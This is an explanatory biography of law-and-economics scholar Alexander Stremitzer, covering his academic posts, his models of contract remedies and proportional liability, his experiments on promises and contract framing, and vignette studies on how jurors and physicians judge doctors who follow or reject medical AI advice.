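# Alexander Stremitzer: career and research in law and economics, from contract theory to AI and law

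## Training and academic posts in Vienna, Bonn, Los Angeles and Zurich

Alexander Stremitzer is Professor of Law, Economics, and Business at ETH Zurich and a former professor of law at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). He began his work in law and economics with mathematical models of contract and liability law, and added experiments on contracts and promises from 2012. Since about 2020 he has also studied how people judge doctors and courts that use artificial intelligence (AI), and AI's role in legal work and law enforcement. Most of his papers have co-authors. In May 2026, his entry in ETH Zurich's publication repository still listed a research unit under his name. His faculty profile at UCLA School of Law lists the same Zurich title and a visiting title in Los Angeles.

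### Law and economics, contract theory and vignette experiments

Law and economics is the study of the incentives that legal rules create and the outcomes that follow. A manufacturer, for instance, may have to decide whether to fit a machine with a safety guard that costs 50. Without the guard, there is a one-in-ten chance of an accident that does 1,000 of harm, so the guard prevents 100 of harm on average. A manufacturer who has to pay for accidents will fit the guard, since 50 is less than 100, but one who never has to pay will save the 50 and leave the risk with the worker. A judge may want to know what the statute requires or what the injured worker deserves, while an economist wants to know which rule would lead the manufacturer to fit the guard. The same reasoning applies to most of the law. The introductory course in the University of Zurich's *Lectures conducted in English (subject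 to change)* for autumn 2026, for example, covers criminal law, property, contracts, competition and intellectual property.

Contract theory is the branch of economics that models agreements between self-interested parties, typically where one knows or does something the other cannot observe. The theorist specifies what each party wants, can do and can see, and who moves when, then works out how both would behave under a given set of terms. The aim is to find terms under which self-interested behaviour leaves the parties jointly as well off as possible. A legal scholar can analyse a legal rule in the same way, such as the compensation a court awards for a broken contract.

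Models of this sort assume a good deal about how people behave, and some questions, such as what a jury will think of a doctor, are hard to settle by assumption. Researchers can study such questions with a vignette experiment, in which they randomly give people different versions of a short story and ask them to judge it. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had about 2,000 American adults each read one of four accounts of a doctor whose patient came to harm, and rate from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. The accounts differed in what an AI system had recommended and whether the doctor accepted the recommendation. Because the accounts were assigned at random, the four groups should be much alike in every other way, and a difference in their ratings too large to be luck must come from the details that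 the researchers changed. However, reading a page of text on a screen is different from serving on a jury, and Tobia and colleagues concede that a real jury would probably hear expert witnesses from both sides.

### From business to law

Stremitzer trained in business before he turned to law. His curriculum vitae (Stremitzer, 2022) lists internships at Gaz de France in Paris and at the consultancy Bain in Munich, and two degrees from 2000, one from the Vienna University of Economics and Business Administration and a master's in international management from HEC Paris. He took his doctorate in business economics in Vienna in 2003, with distinction. His dissertation came out as a book in 2005, titled *Agency Theory: A Structured Approach to Writing Contracts*. Agency theory is the part of contract theory that deals with one party hiring another whose effort it cannot fully see. The book's subtitle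 could also describe the course he has taught for the past ten years.

He completed his last degree, in law, at the University of Vienna in 2006. In 2004 and 2005 he had been a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Bonn, where law and economics share a single faculty. From 2006 to 2009 he held a post there that is listed on his CV as assistant professor, though the German title, *Wissenschaftlicher Mitarbeiter*, is closer to "research associate". At Bonn he taught a course on game theory and the law of obligations with the economist Urs Schweizer. He also taught the economics of contracts, torts and litigation with Schweizer, Christoph Engel and Gerhard Wagner, and the economics of company and securities law with Schweizer, Engel and Holger Fleischer.

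In 2010, after Stremitzer had left for the United States, the Bonn faculty voted in favour of his "Habilitationsaequivalenz". The habilitation is the traditional qualification for a chair in the German-speaking countries. Scholars earn it some years after the doctorate, usually with a second large thesis. A faculty votes for equivalence when it judges that a candidate's other work reaches the same standard. Stremitzer describes the result as "eligibility for tenure", which is about right, since the vote certified that he qualified for a permanent professorship but did not give him another degree or a post.

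### Yale, Los Angeles and Zurich

After short research stays at St. Gallen, Columbia and Yale, Stremitzer spent the academic year 2009–2010 at Yale as a visiting assistant professor in both the law school and the economics department. He and Richard Brooks taught a two-part course on the law and economics of contracts, open to students of law, economics and management. The second part used case studies in contract design. Stremitzer and Brooks wrote one of these, on the construction contracts for the Fehmarn link between Germany and Denmark, with Daniel Alterbaum and Henrik Lando for the Yale School of Management.

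UCLA hired him as an assistant professor of law in 2011 and made him a full professor in 2015. He taught introductory contracts and business bankruptcy, and became associate director of the university's Center of Law & Economics. He had been an academic guest at ETH Zurich in the winter before he started at UCLA.

The ETH Board, which governs Switzerland's federal institutes of technology, appointed Stremitzer full professor at its meeting of 13 and 14 December 2017. Its press release, *13 professors appointed at ETH Zurich and EPFL* (2017), describes him as "one of the world's leading experts" in applying experiments to legal questions. Such praise is usual when employers announce appointments, and the description of his method is more informative. He used mathematical models to form hypotheses about how business partners deal with one another under contract, liability and bankruptcy law,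 then tested them in the laboratory. The release does not mention AI in connection with him, though at the same meeting the Board appointed Elliott Ash, who was already applying machine learning to large sets of legal data.

He joined ETH in May 2018, according to the biography in Max Planck Law's *Automated Private Enforcement*, an event page from 2024 or later. The sources differ on when his UCLA professorship ended. The biography gives 2018, but Stremitzer's own CV gives 2019, which would mean he held both chairs for about a year. The difference is unexplained, but he may have kept the UCLA chair on paper until a visiting title replaced it. The CV lists no UCLA course between autumn 2017 and January 2020, and it lists him as visiting professor and senior scholar in residence there from 2019. In either case, his working base moved to Zurich in 2018.

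He has returned to the United States regularly since then. He taught at UCLA each January from 2020 to 2022, and was a distinguished visiting professor at Northwestern's law school in early 2021 and a visiting professor at Harvard Law School in January 2023.

### Workshops, boards and the contract design course

A good part of Stremitzer's work for the field has been organising workshops where scholars criticise unfinished papers, which is how law and economics checks much of its research. He and Stefan Bechtold founded the Bonn LawEcon Workshop in February 2007, and he helped to run it until the summer of 2009. The workshop continued after he left, and he returned as a speaker in 2017 and 2022. From 2011 to 2018 he helped to organise the corresponding workshop at UCLA. Bechtold is now a colleague in Zurich and, according to Bechtold's ProMarket author page, *Stefan Bechtold*, is Professor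 of Intellectual Property at ETH. The two now organise a workshop and lecture series with Ash, Désirée Klingler and Yoan Hermstrüwer, which ETH shares with the universities of Zurich and St. Gallen, according to the University of Zurich.

His workshops on experimental methods in legal scholarship had the narrower purpose of teaching legal academics to design experiments, which they rarely learn at law school and which few places taught them in 2015. Stremitzer held the first at UCLA in March 2015 and three more with the legal scholar Eric Talley, at UCLA in November 2016, Columbia in March 2018 and ETH in March 2019. Also in 2019, he became scientific co-director of the ETH Decision Science Laboratory, a facility for experiments on how people make decisions.

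The American Law and Economics Association elected Stremitzer to its board in 2020, and its European counterpart did so in 2024. He was deputy chair of the European association's scientific committee in 2021 and organised the programme of the Society for Institutional & Organizational Economics in 2016 and 2017.

His early training probably shows most in his course Contract Design. He has taught it since January 2016, at UCLA, ETH, Northwestern and a summer school in Paris, and he added a clinic to it at ETH in autumn 2021. The University of Zurich lists Contract Design I for autumn 2026. Students first analyse the economics of a deal and then write terms to suit it. They learn to recognise recurring problems such as moral hazard, which arises when one party can slacken without the other noticing. A manager on a fixed salary, for example, has little reason to make an effort the board will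 never see, and a share in the profits provides one. Adverse selection arises when one side knows more than the other about what is for sale, so that the sellers most eager to accept an average price are those with the worst goods. The course also covers terms that induce a party to reveal what it knows, investments that are worthwhile only if a particular deal goes ahead, and agreements that hold mainly because both sides want to keep doing business. The cases come from areas such as oil and gas exploration, film financing, venture capital and executive pay.

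Stremitzer reports that, outside the university, he established a civil rights initiative to protect privacy in Austria, and that the Department of Justice invited him to testify on a national security bill. The CV gives no date for either.

### Co-authors and the turn to AI

Stremitzer's co-authors correspond fairly closely to his posts. His work with Brooks came out of his year at Yale. Their first joint article, on remedies for breach of contract, appeared in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2011. They later ran experiments with Stephan Tontrup on how the wording of a contract affects effort, and published the last of these in 2017. Stremitzer's research on promises dates from his years at UCLA. He wrote two papers on the subject with the economist Florian Ederer, in 2017 and 2018, and two more with Rebecca Stone, in 2019 and 2020. Dorothee Mischkowski also co-wrote the 2019 paper.

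Stremitzer's collaborations on AI began with his move to Zurich. Aileen Nielsen worked at ETH's Center for Law & Economics. Kevin Tobia was an assistant professor at Georgetown's law school in Washington when Buvat and Herrmann interviewed him, Nielsen and Stremitzer about their study of doctors (*Irène Buvat and Ken Herrmann Talk with Alexander Stremitzer, Kevin Tobia*, 2021). Benjamin Chen joined Tobia and Stremitzer for the research on AI judges, which the Center published as a working paper in 2021. Hermstrüwer, who co-organised the Zurich lecture series, worked with Chen and Stremitzer on a follow-up in 2025. Jakob Merane wrote his doctoral dissertation at ETH on detecting data protection violations automatically, using a web crawler and machine learning. He has since co-authored work on privacy enforcement and tests of how well language models handle legal questions.

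Stremitzer had written about machine learning once before, in a three-page comment of 2012 on a paper in which Talley and a co-author used it to analyse clauses in merger agreements. He took the subject no further for seven years. In 2019 he taught Internet Privacy at ETH in the spring and a new course, Law & Tech, in the autumn. In the same year W. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen published an article in the medical journal *JAMA* on the liability of doctors who use AI. The article was based on legal doctrine and had no data on jurors. Tobia told Buvat (2021) that this analysis was part of what the team expected at the outset. Tobia and colleagues modelled their four stories closely on the article's examples, so that they could not be accused of writing stories to fit their own hypothesis. They collected their data in March 2020, with money from ETH, and published in January 2021.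 In 2020 Stremitzer and Merane also wrote an article in German for company board members on the legal limits of AI and the new liability risks it brings.

Stremitzer had written on related subjects before these first AI papers. He published a chapter on the economics of directors' liability in 2005, with Georg Eckert and Kristoffel Grechenig, and an article in 2008 on how to calculate damages in medical malpractice cases when the cause of the harm is uncertain. He also continued his earlier lines of research after he began working on AI. ETH Zurich's repository includes a 2024 chapter, with Martin Monsch, on liability for a lost chance, and a 2025 model, with Karol Rutkowski, of how plaintiffs who share the cost of a lawsuit can exploit one another when they settle.

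## Theory and laboratory experiments on contracts, promises and liability

### Investment for the other side's benefit

Much of Stremitzer's theoretical work is about what economists call cooperative investments, in which a seller can spend money on something that mainly benefits the buyer. In his main example, a car manufacturer hires an engineering firm to develop a motor. The more the firm spends on the design, the better the motor is likely to be. A better motor is worth more to the manufacturer, but it doesn't save the firm money and has little value to anyone else.

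Suppose the motor is worth 20 to the manufacturer with an ordinary design and 30 with a better one. The better design costs the firm an extra 6, and building the motor costs 12 in either case. The better design is worth having, since it adds 10 of value for 6 of spending. But if the two sides have no contract and bargain only when the prototype is ready, the firm will not pay for it. It would have spent the 6 by then, and if the parties split the gain equally, it would receive only 5 of the extra 10. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

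Che and Hausch (1999) argued in *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting* that the parties do no better by signing a contract first than by bargaining afterwards, unless they can commit themselves not to renegotiate. Under a contract that sets a price for a motor, the firm receives the same amount whether the motor is worth 20 or 30, so it has even less reason to invest than without a contract. (A fixed price works much better when the seller invests to cut its own costs, because the seller keeps the savings.) The parties could try harsher terms, but the firm knows in advance that they will renegotiate any term that would leave them both worse off.

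Their argument assumes that a court cannot verify quality. In *Standard Breach Remedies, Quality Thresholds, and Cooperative Investments*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2012, Stremitzer (2008) argues that this assumption is too strong. A court that can tell whether the firm delivered a motor must be able to tell a motor from something else, so it can verify at least a minimum of quality. Real contracts also usually have a quality standard. If the parties do not write one, American law generally requires the goods to be fit for their ordinary purpose.

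With a quality standard in place, the ordinary remedy for breach, expectation damages, gives the firm a reason to invest. These damages compensate the victim of a breach with enough money to put them where performance would have. Suppose the contract promises a motor worth 30 at a price of 24. If the firm delivers one worth 20, it owes damages of 10 and keeps 2 after building costs. If it pays for the better design, it owes nothing and keeps 6, so it invests.

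More generally, let *p* be the price, *c* the cost of building, *q* the promised value and *v* the value delivered. Before design spending, a firm that falls short keeps *p − c − (q − v)*, so each unit of extra value saves it one unit of damages. Once *v* reaches *q*, it keeps *p − c* however good the motor is, and has no reason to improve it further. A low standard therefore gives the firm only a limited incentive to invest. If the contract promised a motor worth 24, the firm would owe 4 for the ordinary design, and would rather pay that than spend 6.

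To get the full incentive, the parties have to promise the best quality anyone could produce, in what economists call a Cadillac contract. Removal companies do something like this when they promise to deliver everything intact and then pay for what they break. Few other businesses sign contracts they expect to breach most of the time, and Stremitzer concedes that the result may be more useful as advice on writing contracts than as a description of how people write them. *Breach Remedies Inducing Hybrid Investments* (Göller and Stremitzer, 2014) extended the result to sellers who invest both in quality and in cutting their own costs.

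To award these damages, a court must be able to verify that the motor fell short and how much value the manufacturer lost as a result. It does not need to know how much the firm spent, which is an advantage over reliance damages. Those repay the victim's spending, and Yeon-Koo Che and Tai-Yeong Chung had recommended them for cooperative investments. Contractors have an incentive to inflate their costs, and Stremitzer cites a report that seven agencies monitored American defence contractors. But the value of a custom-made motor can be just as hard to establish.

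Stremitzer therefore proposes a remedy under which the court only has to decide whether the motor is better or worse than a benchmark, such as a competitor's existing product. If the motor falls below this threshold, the manufacturer may insist on delivery or cancel and get its money back. If the motor passes, either side can enforce the contract. With a threshold of 25 and a price of 24, a firm that pays for the better design passes and keeps 6. A firm that does not pay for it produces a motor worth 20, which the manufacturer will refuse to buy for 24. The two then renegotiate over a gain of 8, and the firm gets 4, so it is better off investing in the design.

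But the price has to be right. At 21, the firm would keep only 3 by investing, less than the 4 it would get without investing. Where luck also affects quality, too high a price would make the firm overspend to improve its chance of meeting the threshold. Stremitzer proves that a suitable price exists for any threshold between the cost of building and the highest possible quality. The proof depends on the parties being able to renegotiate, and the remedy may fail if quality has several dimensions and the court looks at only some of them.

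### When a buyer should be able to cancel

The right to cancel a purchase and get one's money back existed in ancient Rome, where market magistrates let buyers of defective slaves and animals choose between returning them and paying less. Lawyers now call the cancellation rescission and the repayment restitution. Later courts made rescission harder to get, partly because they feared that buyers would use small defects to escape bargains they regretted. In *Remedies On and Off Contract*, Brooks and Stremitzer (2011) argue that the law should make rescission easy, provided that the buyer recovers only the price.

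A man might pay 100 for a suit that would be worth 180 to him if it were flawless, but is worth 140 because of a flaw. If he keeps it and collects damages of 40, he is 80 better off than if he had never bought it. He therefore keeps it, since returning it would only put him back where he started. But if he no longer likes the suit, and even a flawless one is now worth only 80 to him, keeping it with damages leaves him 20 worse off. He will then return it, and he is better off than if the suit had been flawless and he had been unable to return it.

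The legal scholar Andrew Kull concluded from cases like this that rational parties would never agree to such a right, since it mainly helps people who have made a bad bargain. Brooks and Stremitzer reply that the right matters even if nobody uses it. A seller who knows that buyers can return defective goods can avoid returns by improving quality, so that buyers rarely have the right to cancel, or by lowering the price, so that they rarely want to. The lower price depends on the parties sometimes being unable to renegotiate and on the seller having some market power, since sellers in a fully competitive market have no profit to give up.

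Brooks and Stremitzer worry more about a different reform. American and German law, among others, now let a buyer return goods and claim expectation damages as well. The man who wanted the suit would then get back his 100 and another 80 in damages, which leaves him as well off as if he had kept it. If the shop has no use for the suit and sells it back to him for 70, half of what it is worth to him, he gains 150 in total, so he should always return it. If he could recover only the price, returning the suit and buying it back would gain him 70, which is less than the 80 from keeping it.

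Easy cancellation also has costs, as Brooks and Stremitzer acknowledge. In 1972 a Chicago scrap dealer chartered a ship, the *Pandora*, when rates were low. Rates then rose, and the owners looked for a way out of the contract and cancelled when a payment was slightly late. The dealer promptly chartered the same ship again at the market rate, so the ship's user didn't change, but both sides had spent money on the dispute. Michael Aikins argued in a reply, *Off-Contract Harms*, that the article's analysis of the effects on the market was incomplete and its recommendations misplaced. The case for easy cancellation is theoretical, and it would take data to show how often sellers would respond with better goods or lower prices.

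### Proportional liability for careless doctors

In medical malpractice cases, courts often cannot tell whether the doctor's carelessness made any difference. Stremitzer's 2008 article on malpractice damages was about this kind of uncertainty. Schweizer, whose courses Stremitzer shared in Bonn, discusses three European examples in which a faulty diagnosis delayed the right treatment.

Suppose that 80% of patients with some condition die after careless treatment, and 50% die after careful treatment. Of the 80 deaths among 100 carelessly treated patients, 50 would have happened anyway, so the probability that carelessness caused a given death is 30/80, or 37.5%. A court that asks whether carelessness was more likely than not the cause will award nothing, and the doctor will have no financial reason to take care. Under proportional liability, a careless doctor pays a share of the loss equal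 to the probability of having caused it, here 37.5%. If the loss is 1,000, the doctor pays 375 in 80% of cases, or 300 on average, which is exactly the average harm that carelessness adds.

Proportional liability pays almost no family the right amount. Of eight families who lose someone after careless treatment, three have lost a person whom careful treatment would have saved, and they get far too little. The other five get money for a death that the doctor did not cause. When nobody can tell which families are which, any rule will pay some of them the wrong amount. In *The Robustness Case for Proportional Liability*, Stremitzer and Tabbach (2014) judge the rules by how they make people behave.

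Stremitzer and Tabbach compare proportional liability mainly with full liability, under which a careless doctor pays for the whole loss. Courts often impose full liability once a patient has shown that carelessness raised the risk. Shmuel Leshem and Geoffrey Miller recommended it in 2009 because it leads more people to meet the legal standard of care. Stremitzer and Tabbach answer that more compliance is certain to be good only if the court has set the right standard. Courts may set it too high, for instance because a precaution looks obvious in hindsight. Some defendants also cannot pay what they owe.

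The example can include both problems. Careful treatment costs the doctor 100 in effort and prevents 300 of expected harm, so it is worthwhile. A further precaution costs 60 and lowers the risk of death only from 50% to 48%, which prevents only 20 of expected harm, so it is wasteful, but the court wrongly requires it. The table gives the total expected cost, including effort and damages, for a doctor who can pay any award and for one who has only 190.

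| What the doctor does | Full liability, can pay | Full liability, has 190 | Proportional liability, can pay | Proportional liability, has 190 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless treatment | 800 | 152 | 320 | 152 |
| Careful treatment | 600 | 195 | 120 | 120 |
| Careful treatment and the wasteful precaution | 160 | 160 | 160 | 160 |

Under full liability, the doctor who can pay takes the wasteful precaution, because leaving it out means paying for every death. The doctor with 190 finds the standard too expensive to meet and does not treat patients carefully. Under proportional liability, both choose careful treatment without the extra precaution, which is the best outcome. Leaving it out costs them only 20 on average, because the precaution would rarely have saved anyone. Stremitzer and Tabbach point out that a rule that imposes less liability can therefore produce more care.

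They prove that proportional liability does at least as well as the other negligence rules they consider, and better when courts make mistakes or defendants lack money. It also does better than strict liability, under which the injurer pays for all harm whether careless or not, provided the standard of care is not too low. They conclude that courts should refuse evidence about what caused a particular patient's death, even if the evidence is free, because without it they must use the better rule. *All-or-Nothing, or Something*, a general theory of proportional liability, is more cautious. It favours the proportional rule when neither the parties nor the court know what happened, as is usually the case with a delayed diagnosis, but an all-or-nothing rule when the parties know but cannot prove it.

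### Why people keep promises

In all these models, people do what benefits them most, given what a court will do. But people also keep promises that no court will enforce. Someone who has promised to help a friend move house may turn up because she gave her word, or because she knows the friend is counting on her. The two reasons are hard to separate because a promise usually raises the other person's expectations.

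In 2008 the economist Christoph Vanberg tested whether people keep promises to avoid disappointing expectations or because they want to keep their word for its own sake. Participants exchanged messages, and some then had to decide how to treat a new partner, who might have received a promise from somebody else. New partners who had received a promise had equally high expectations, but the participant had not raised them. Vanberg found that expectations could not account for the effect of promises, and concluded that people want to keep their word for its own sake.

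Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, used an unreliable random device in a laboratory experiment to vary people's expectations. A person who has received a promise expects less if chance may well prevent the promisor from keeping it, and the promisor knows this. Ederer and Stremitzer could therefore change what promisors thought the other side expected, with no court or reputation at stake. This significantly affected promisors' behavior. They were more generous when they would otherwise have disappointed someone, which economists call guilt aversion.

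Both results could be right, although they look contradictory. Neither experiment varied both promises and expectations. Ederer and Stremitzer suggest that people care about another person's expectations when their own promise created those expectations. That would explain why Vanberg's participants felt less bound to a new partner, whose expectations someone else had created. It would also mean that how strongly a promise binds people depends on what the other person expects, which would not be the case if only keeping one's word mattered.

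People who receive promises also seem to use their own reliance to make promisors keep them. A supplier with an informal promise of a large order might build a bigger workshop than it needs, because the customer will then find it harder to back out. In laboratory work reported in *Promises, Reliance, and Psychological Lock-In*, Stone and Stremitzer (2020) found that promisors were more likely to keep a promise the more the other person had relied on it. The other person anticipated this and invested too much in order to lock the promisor in.

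Legal enforcement can reduce this overinvestment, since people who can go to court have less need to make the other side feel guilty. In standard theory, enforcement has the opposite effect, because a party who will be fully compensated for a breach is insured and may invest too much, ignoring the chance that the deal will fall through. Stone and Stremitzer's result gives a reason to think that enforcement does less harm than this theory predicts, and perhaps some good, though it does not refute the theory.

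Games like these can isolate a cause because the experimenter controls what each person knows and can do. They are much weaker evidence of how strong that cause is in business, where the sums are larger and reputation matters. Promises can also affect behavior outside the laboratory. *Promises on the go* reports two experiments with 406 German students at a cafeteria. In the first, 63% of those who had promised to return at least half of a €4 payment did so, although breaking the promise would have cost them nothing. In a group that had made no promise, only 22% returned money. But the students were deciding for themselves about a few euros, whereas a company's decision may involve managers who never made the promise and lawyers who advise breaking it.

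### Bonuses, deductions and ambitious rules

A contract's wording can also affect how hard people work. An employer might pay 100 plus 1 for every item above 50, or 150 less 1 for every item short of 100. A worker who makes 80 items earns 130 under either contract, but the second describes the missing 20 items as a loss. People tend to dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so one might expect the second contract to produce more effort.

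In *Framing Contracts* (2012), Brooks, Stremitzer and Tontrup used a laboratory experiment to study why people respond to the threat of a deduction from their bonus. Participants took the threat as a sign that earning the full bonus was normal, and tried to do so. The experiment also found evidence of an endowment effect, which is the tendency to value something more once it seems to belong to you. In *Stretch It but Don't Break It* (2017), the three researchers showed that people's beliefs about what is normal can outweigh their dislike of losses. Workers given a low target infer that others produce little, and reduce their own effort. According to *Bias-Self-Management and the Role of Autonomy in Motivating*, which summarises the experiments, describing pay as a loss raises effort only if the target suits the workers' abilities and preferences.

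Ferraro and Tracy (2022) combined the results of earlier studies in *A reassessment of the potential for loss-framed incentive contracts to increase productivity* and found support for this warning. Loss framing raised productivity by 0.33 standard deviations in laboratories, a modest effect relative to the usual differences between workers, but by only 0.02 in field experiments. Ferraro and Tracy also found signs that laboratory studies with positive results were more likely to be published.

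Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank, in *The Negative Consequences of Loss-framed Performance Incentives*, report an experiment with 294 American car dealers. Dealers who received their bonuses in advance, and had to repay them if they missed their targets, sold 5% fewer vehicles than dealers on financially identical ordinary contracts, a revenue loss of $45 million. Laboratory experiments were thus a poor guide to the size of the effect of contract framing, although Brooks and colleagues had correctly identified one way such framing could go wrong.

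Countries whose constitutions list more rights tend to have worse human rights records. Long lists might do harm, but countries with bad records might also add more rights, or something in their history might explain both. Comparing countries cannot easily settle this, so Leibovitch, Stremitzer and Versteeg (2019) designed an experiment on ambitious rules that modelled the problem on a small scale and let them set the rules themselves. They reported it in *Aspirational Rules*, a draft of the article that Leibovitch and Stremitzer published in 2022.

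In one experiment, participants promised to perform a duty for a fixed wage before learning what it was. The duty had several parts, each with a rule stating how much effort it required. Participants' effort affected other people's welfare, but nobody enforced the promise. When the rule for one part required extreme effort instead of a reasonable amount, participants put less effort into that part on average. They sometimes also complied less with the unchanged rules for the other parts.

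This makes it more plausible that an unrealistic list of rights could weaken respect for the realistic ones. But unlike a participant, a government often writes the rules it is supposed to follow, and courts or voters may punish it for breaking them.

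## Experiments on how people judge doctors and courts that use AI

### The chemotherapy experiment

Malpractice law generally protects doctors who give standard care, the treatment doctors customarily give for a condition. Medical AI is appealing partly because it can recommend something else, such as an unusual dose that suits a particular patient. In their 2019 article, Price, Gerke and Cohen warned that the law might deter doctors from taking such advice, since a doctor who departs from standard care and harms a patient runs a greater risk of liability. They had almost no case law to go on, so they worked through eight scenarios. According to AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, they concluded that doctors would currently face liability only if they did not follow standard care.

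Their warning depends on jurors also treating custom as the test. In an interview for Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*, Stremitzer suggested that accepting the AI's advice could be the new standard instead.

In Tobia and colleagues' test story, a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer consults Oncology-AI, an approved system that the hospital uses routinely. The system recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor follows the recommendation or gives the other dose, and the patient is harmed either way.

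Tobia and colleagues set out four models of how people might judge this doctor. Under the follow-AI model, people care only whether the doctor took the AI's advice. Under the follow-standard-care model, they care only whether the patient got the usual dose. Under the follow-both model, they care about both, and under the discretionary model they care about neither, because they leave such decisions to doctors. The models differ most when the AI recommends an unusual dose. The doctor should then accept the advice if the follow-AI model is right and reject it if the follow-standard-care model is right. If the follow-both model is right, either choice counts against the doctor in one respect.

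The doctor who accepted standard advice received the highest average reasonableness rating, 5.77 out of 7, where a higher score implies less liability. Accepting nonstandard advice earned 5.09, rejecting nonstandard advice 4.55, and rejecting standard advice 3.87. Doctors who followed the AI averaged 5.43 and those who did not averaged 4.21, a difference of 1.22 points. Doctors who gave the standard dose averaged 5.16 and those who did not averaged 4.48, a difference of 0.68. Both factors affected the ratings, as Tobia and colleagues had predicted, but following the AI's advice had nearly twice the effect of giving the standard dose. Price, Gerke and Cohen were right that an unusual treatment counts against a doctor, but they did not foresee that refusing the AI's advice would count against the doctor more.

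Most participants (77%) rated the importance of both the AI's advice and custom at or above the midpoint. Ratings of the doctor who accepted the unusual advice clustered around a single point on the scale. They should have clustered around two points if the averages had combined two groups, one that cared only about the AI and one that cared only about custom.

It is less clear that people were deferring to AI as such. Whenever the doctor in the story rejected the AI's advice, the advice turned out to be right, so participants may simply have blamed the doctor for ignoring a correct warning. The experiment did not include a version in which a human colleague gave the advice, which would have helped separate these explanations.

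### The same story in Germany

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports repeats of the experiment with new samples of American and German adults in 2023 and with German physicians in 2023 and 2024. Stremitzer, Tobia and Nielsen were again co-authors.

The physicians' judgments matter because German malpractice cases have no jury. A judge leads the inquiry and routinely appoints an independent medical expert, whose opinion often decides whether the doctor was careless. The parties may also bring experts, but these usually carry less weight. A German doctor who ignored an AI's advice therefore has to convince another doctor rather than a lay jury. The German adults served as a comparison group because a difference between American adults and German physicians could come from nationality or profession.

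| AI's advice | Doctor's response | Dose given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accepted | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Rejected | Nonstandard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard | Accepted | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Rejected | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

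(The article prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an evident misprint on a 7-point scale.)

The physicians were the most lenient group, rating the doctor 0.67 points higher than American adults did. German adults were slightly harsher than the Americans, so the physicians' leniency probably comes from their profession and not their country. The physicians also gave more weight to the AI's advice than to the standard dose. By the same averaging as before, following the advice raised their ratings by 0.50 points and giving the standard dose raised them by 0.22. German adults gave the standard dose more weight, with increases of about 0.2 points for following the AI and 0.3 for the standard dose.

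Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the follow-both model describes all three groups best, but the data don't show this for the physicians. The study had only 248 physicians, and the effect of the standard dose on their answers was small enough to be due to chance, so the follow-AI model fits those answers about as well.

The replication found the same pattern among Americans, but the effect was smaller. In 2020, respondents rated a doctor who accepted standard advice 1.90 points higher than one who rejected it. In the replication, the gap was 0.71. It shrank mostly because the rating of the doctor who rejected the advice rose from just below the midpoint of the scale to well above it. Sampling error is unlikely to explain a drop this large. Americans may have become less inclined to blame a doctor for overruling a computer, but two surveys three years apart cannot establish that, and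 the newest answers are two or three years old.

### What "statistically equivalent" means

Tacconelli and colleagues also report that accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice were "statistically equivalent". An ordinary significance test cannot show this, because it may find no difference simply because the sample is too small. In an equivalence test, researchers choose in advance the largest difference they would consider unimportant, then check whether the data rule out a larger one. Passing the test means that the difference is probably below that limit, though it may not be zero.

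In the 2020 experiment, the difference of 0.54 points between accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice was statistically significant but still passed the equivalence test. Both studies set the bound for that test at half a standard deviation, or between 0.7 and 0.9 points in these samples. That is generous, since the main American finding of the replication is a gap of 0.71 points.

The ranges of plausible values are more informative than the finding of equivalence. For American adults in 2023, the advantage of accepting nonstandard advice was plausibly between −0.10 and 0.36 points, so it was small at most. For the German physicians, it was plausibly between −0.12 and 0.67 points, and the upper end is nearly as much as they deducted for rejecting standard advice.

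Both studies also discarded a large share of their participants. Of the 2,060 people who completed the first survey, 693 failed questions that checked whether they had understood the story. The replication lost 48% of its American adults, 41% of its German adults and 36% of its physicians, including people who did not finish. Researchers have good reason to drop people who misread the story, but real juries can include people who misunderstand the facts. Tobia and colleagues got the same results when they included everyone.

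All of this evidence comes from one story about one drug. Participants heard no witnesses. The physicians came from four university hospitals and may have had little experience of testifying. Participants in the replication were told that the doctor's decision had caused the harm, so the replication provides no evidence about cases where causation is uncertain, for which Stremitzer and Tabbach recommend proportional liability.

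The ratings also apply only to cases in which a patient has been harmed. A doctor's overall risk depends on how likely harm is, and Tobia and colleagues say that a doctor who is confident the AI is wrong should be prepared to overrule it. Neither study compares doctors who have an AI system with doctors who have none, so they do not show whether a hospital would raise or lower its doctors' risk by buying one.

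### The dispute over doctors' liability

Reasonableness ratings do not translate directly into verdicts. A team led by Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, asked more than 1,300 people about radiologists who had missed something on a scan. They published the results in the journal *NEJM AI* in June 2025, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Bettelheim (2026) based the 23 November news report *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* on this study.

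In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. When an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist disagreed, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient. In the other case, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. There, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the cancer. Both shares were higher than when the AI had also missed the problem. Participants were more lenient towards the radiologist if they learned how often the AI made errors, which suggests that a defence lawyer should try to present the error rate to the jury.

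A smaller experiment by members of the same team, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, varied how the radiologist worked. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 mock jurors read about the brain bleed. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's warning already on it, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it once before the warning and again afterwards. The mistake and the injury were the same in both cases. The experiment did not test why the judgments differed, but a first reading without the AI may show jurors that the doctor did some independent thinking.

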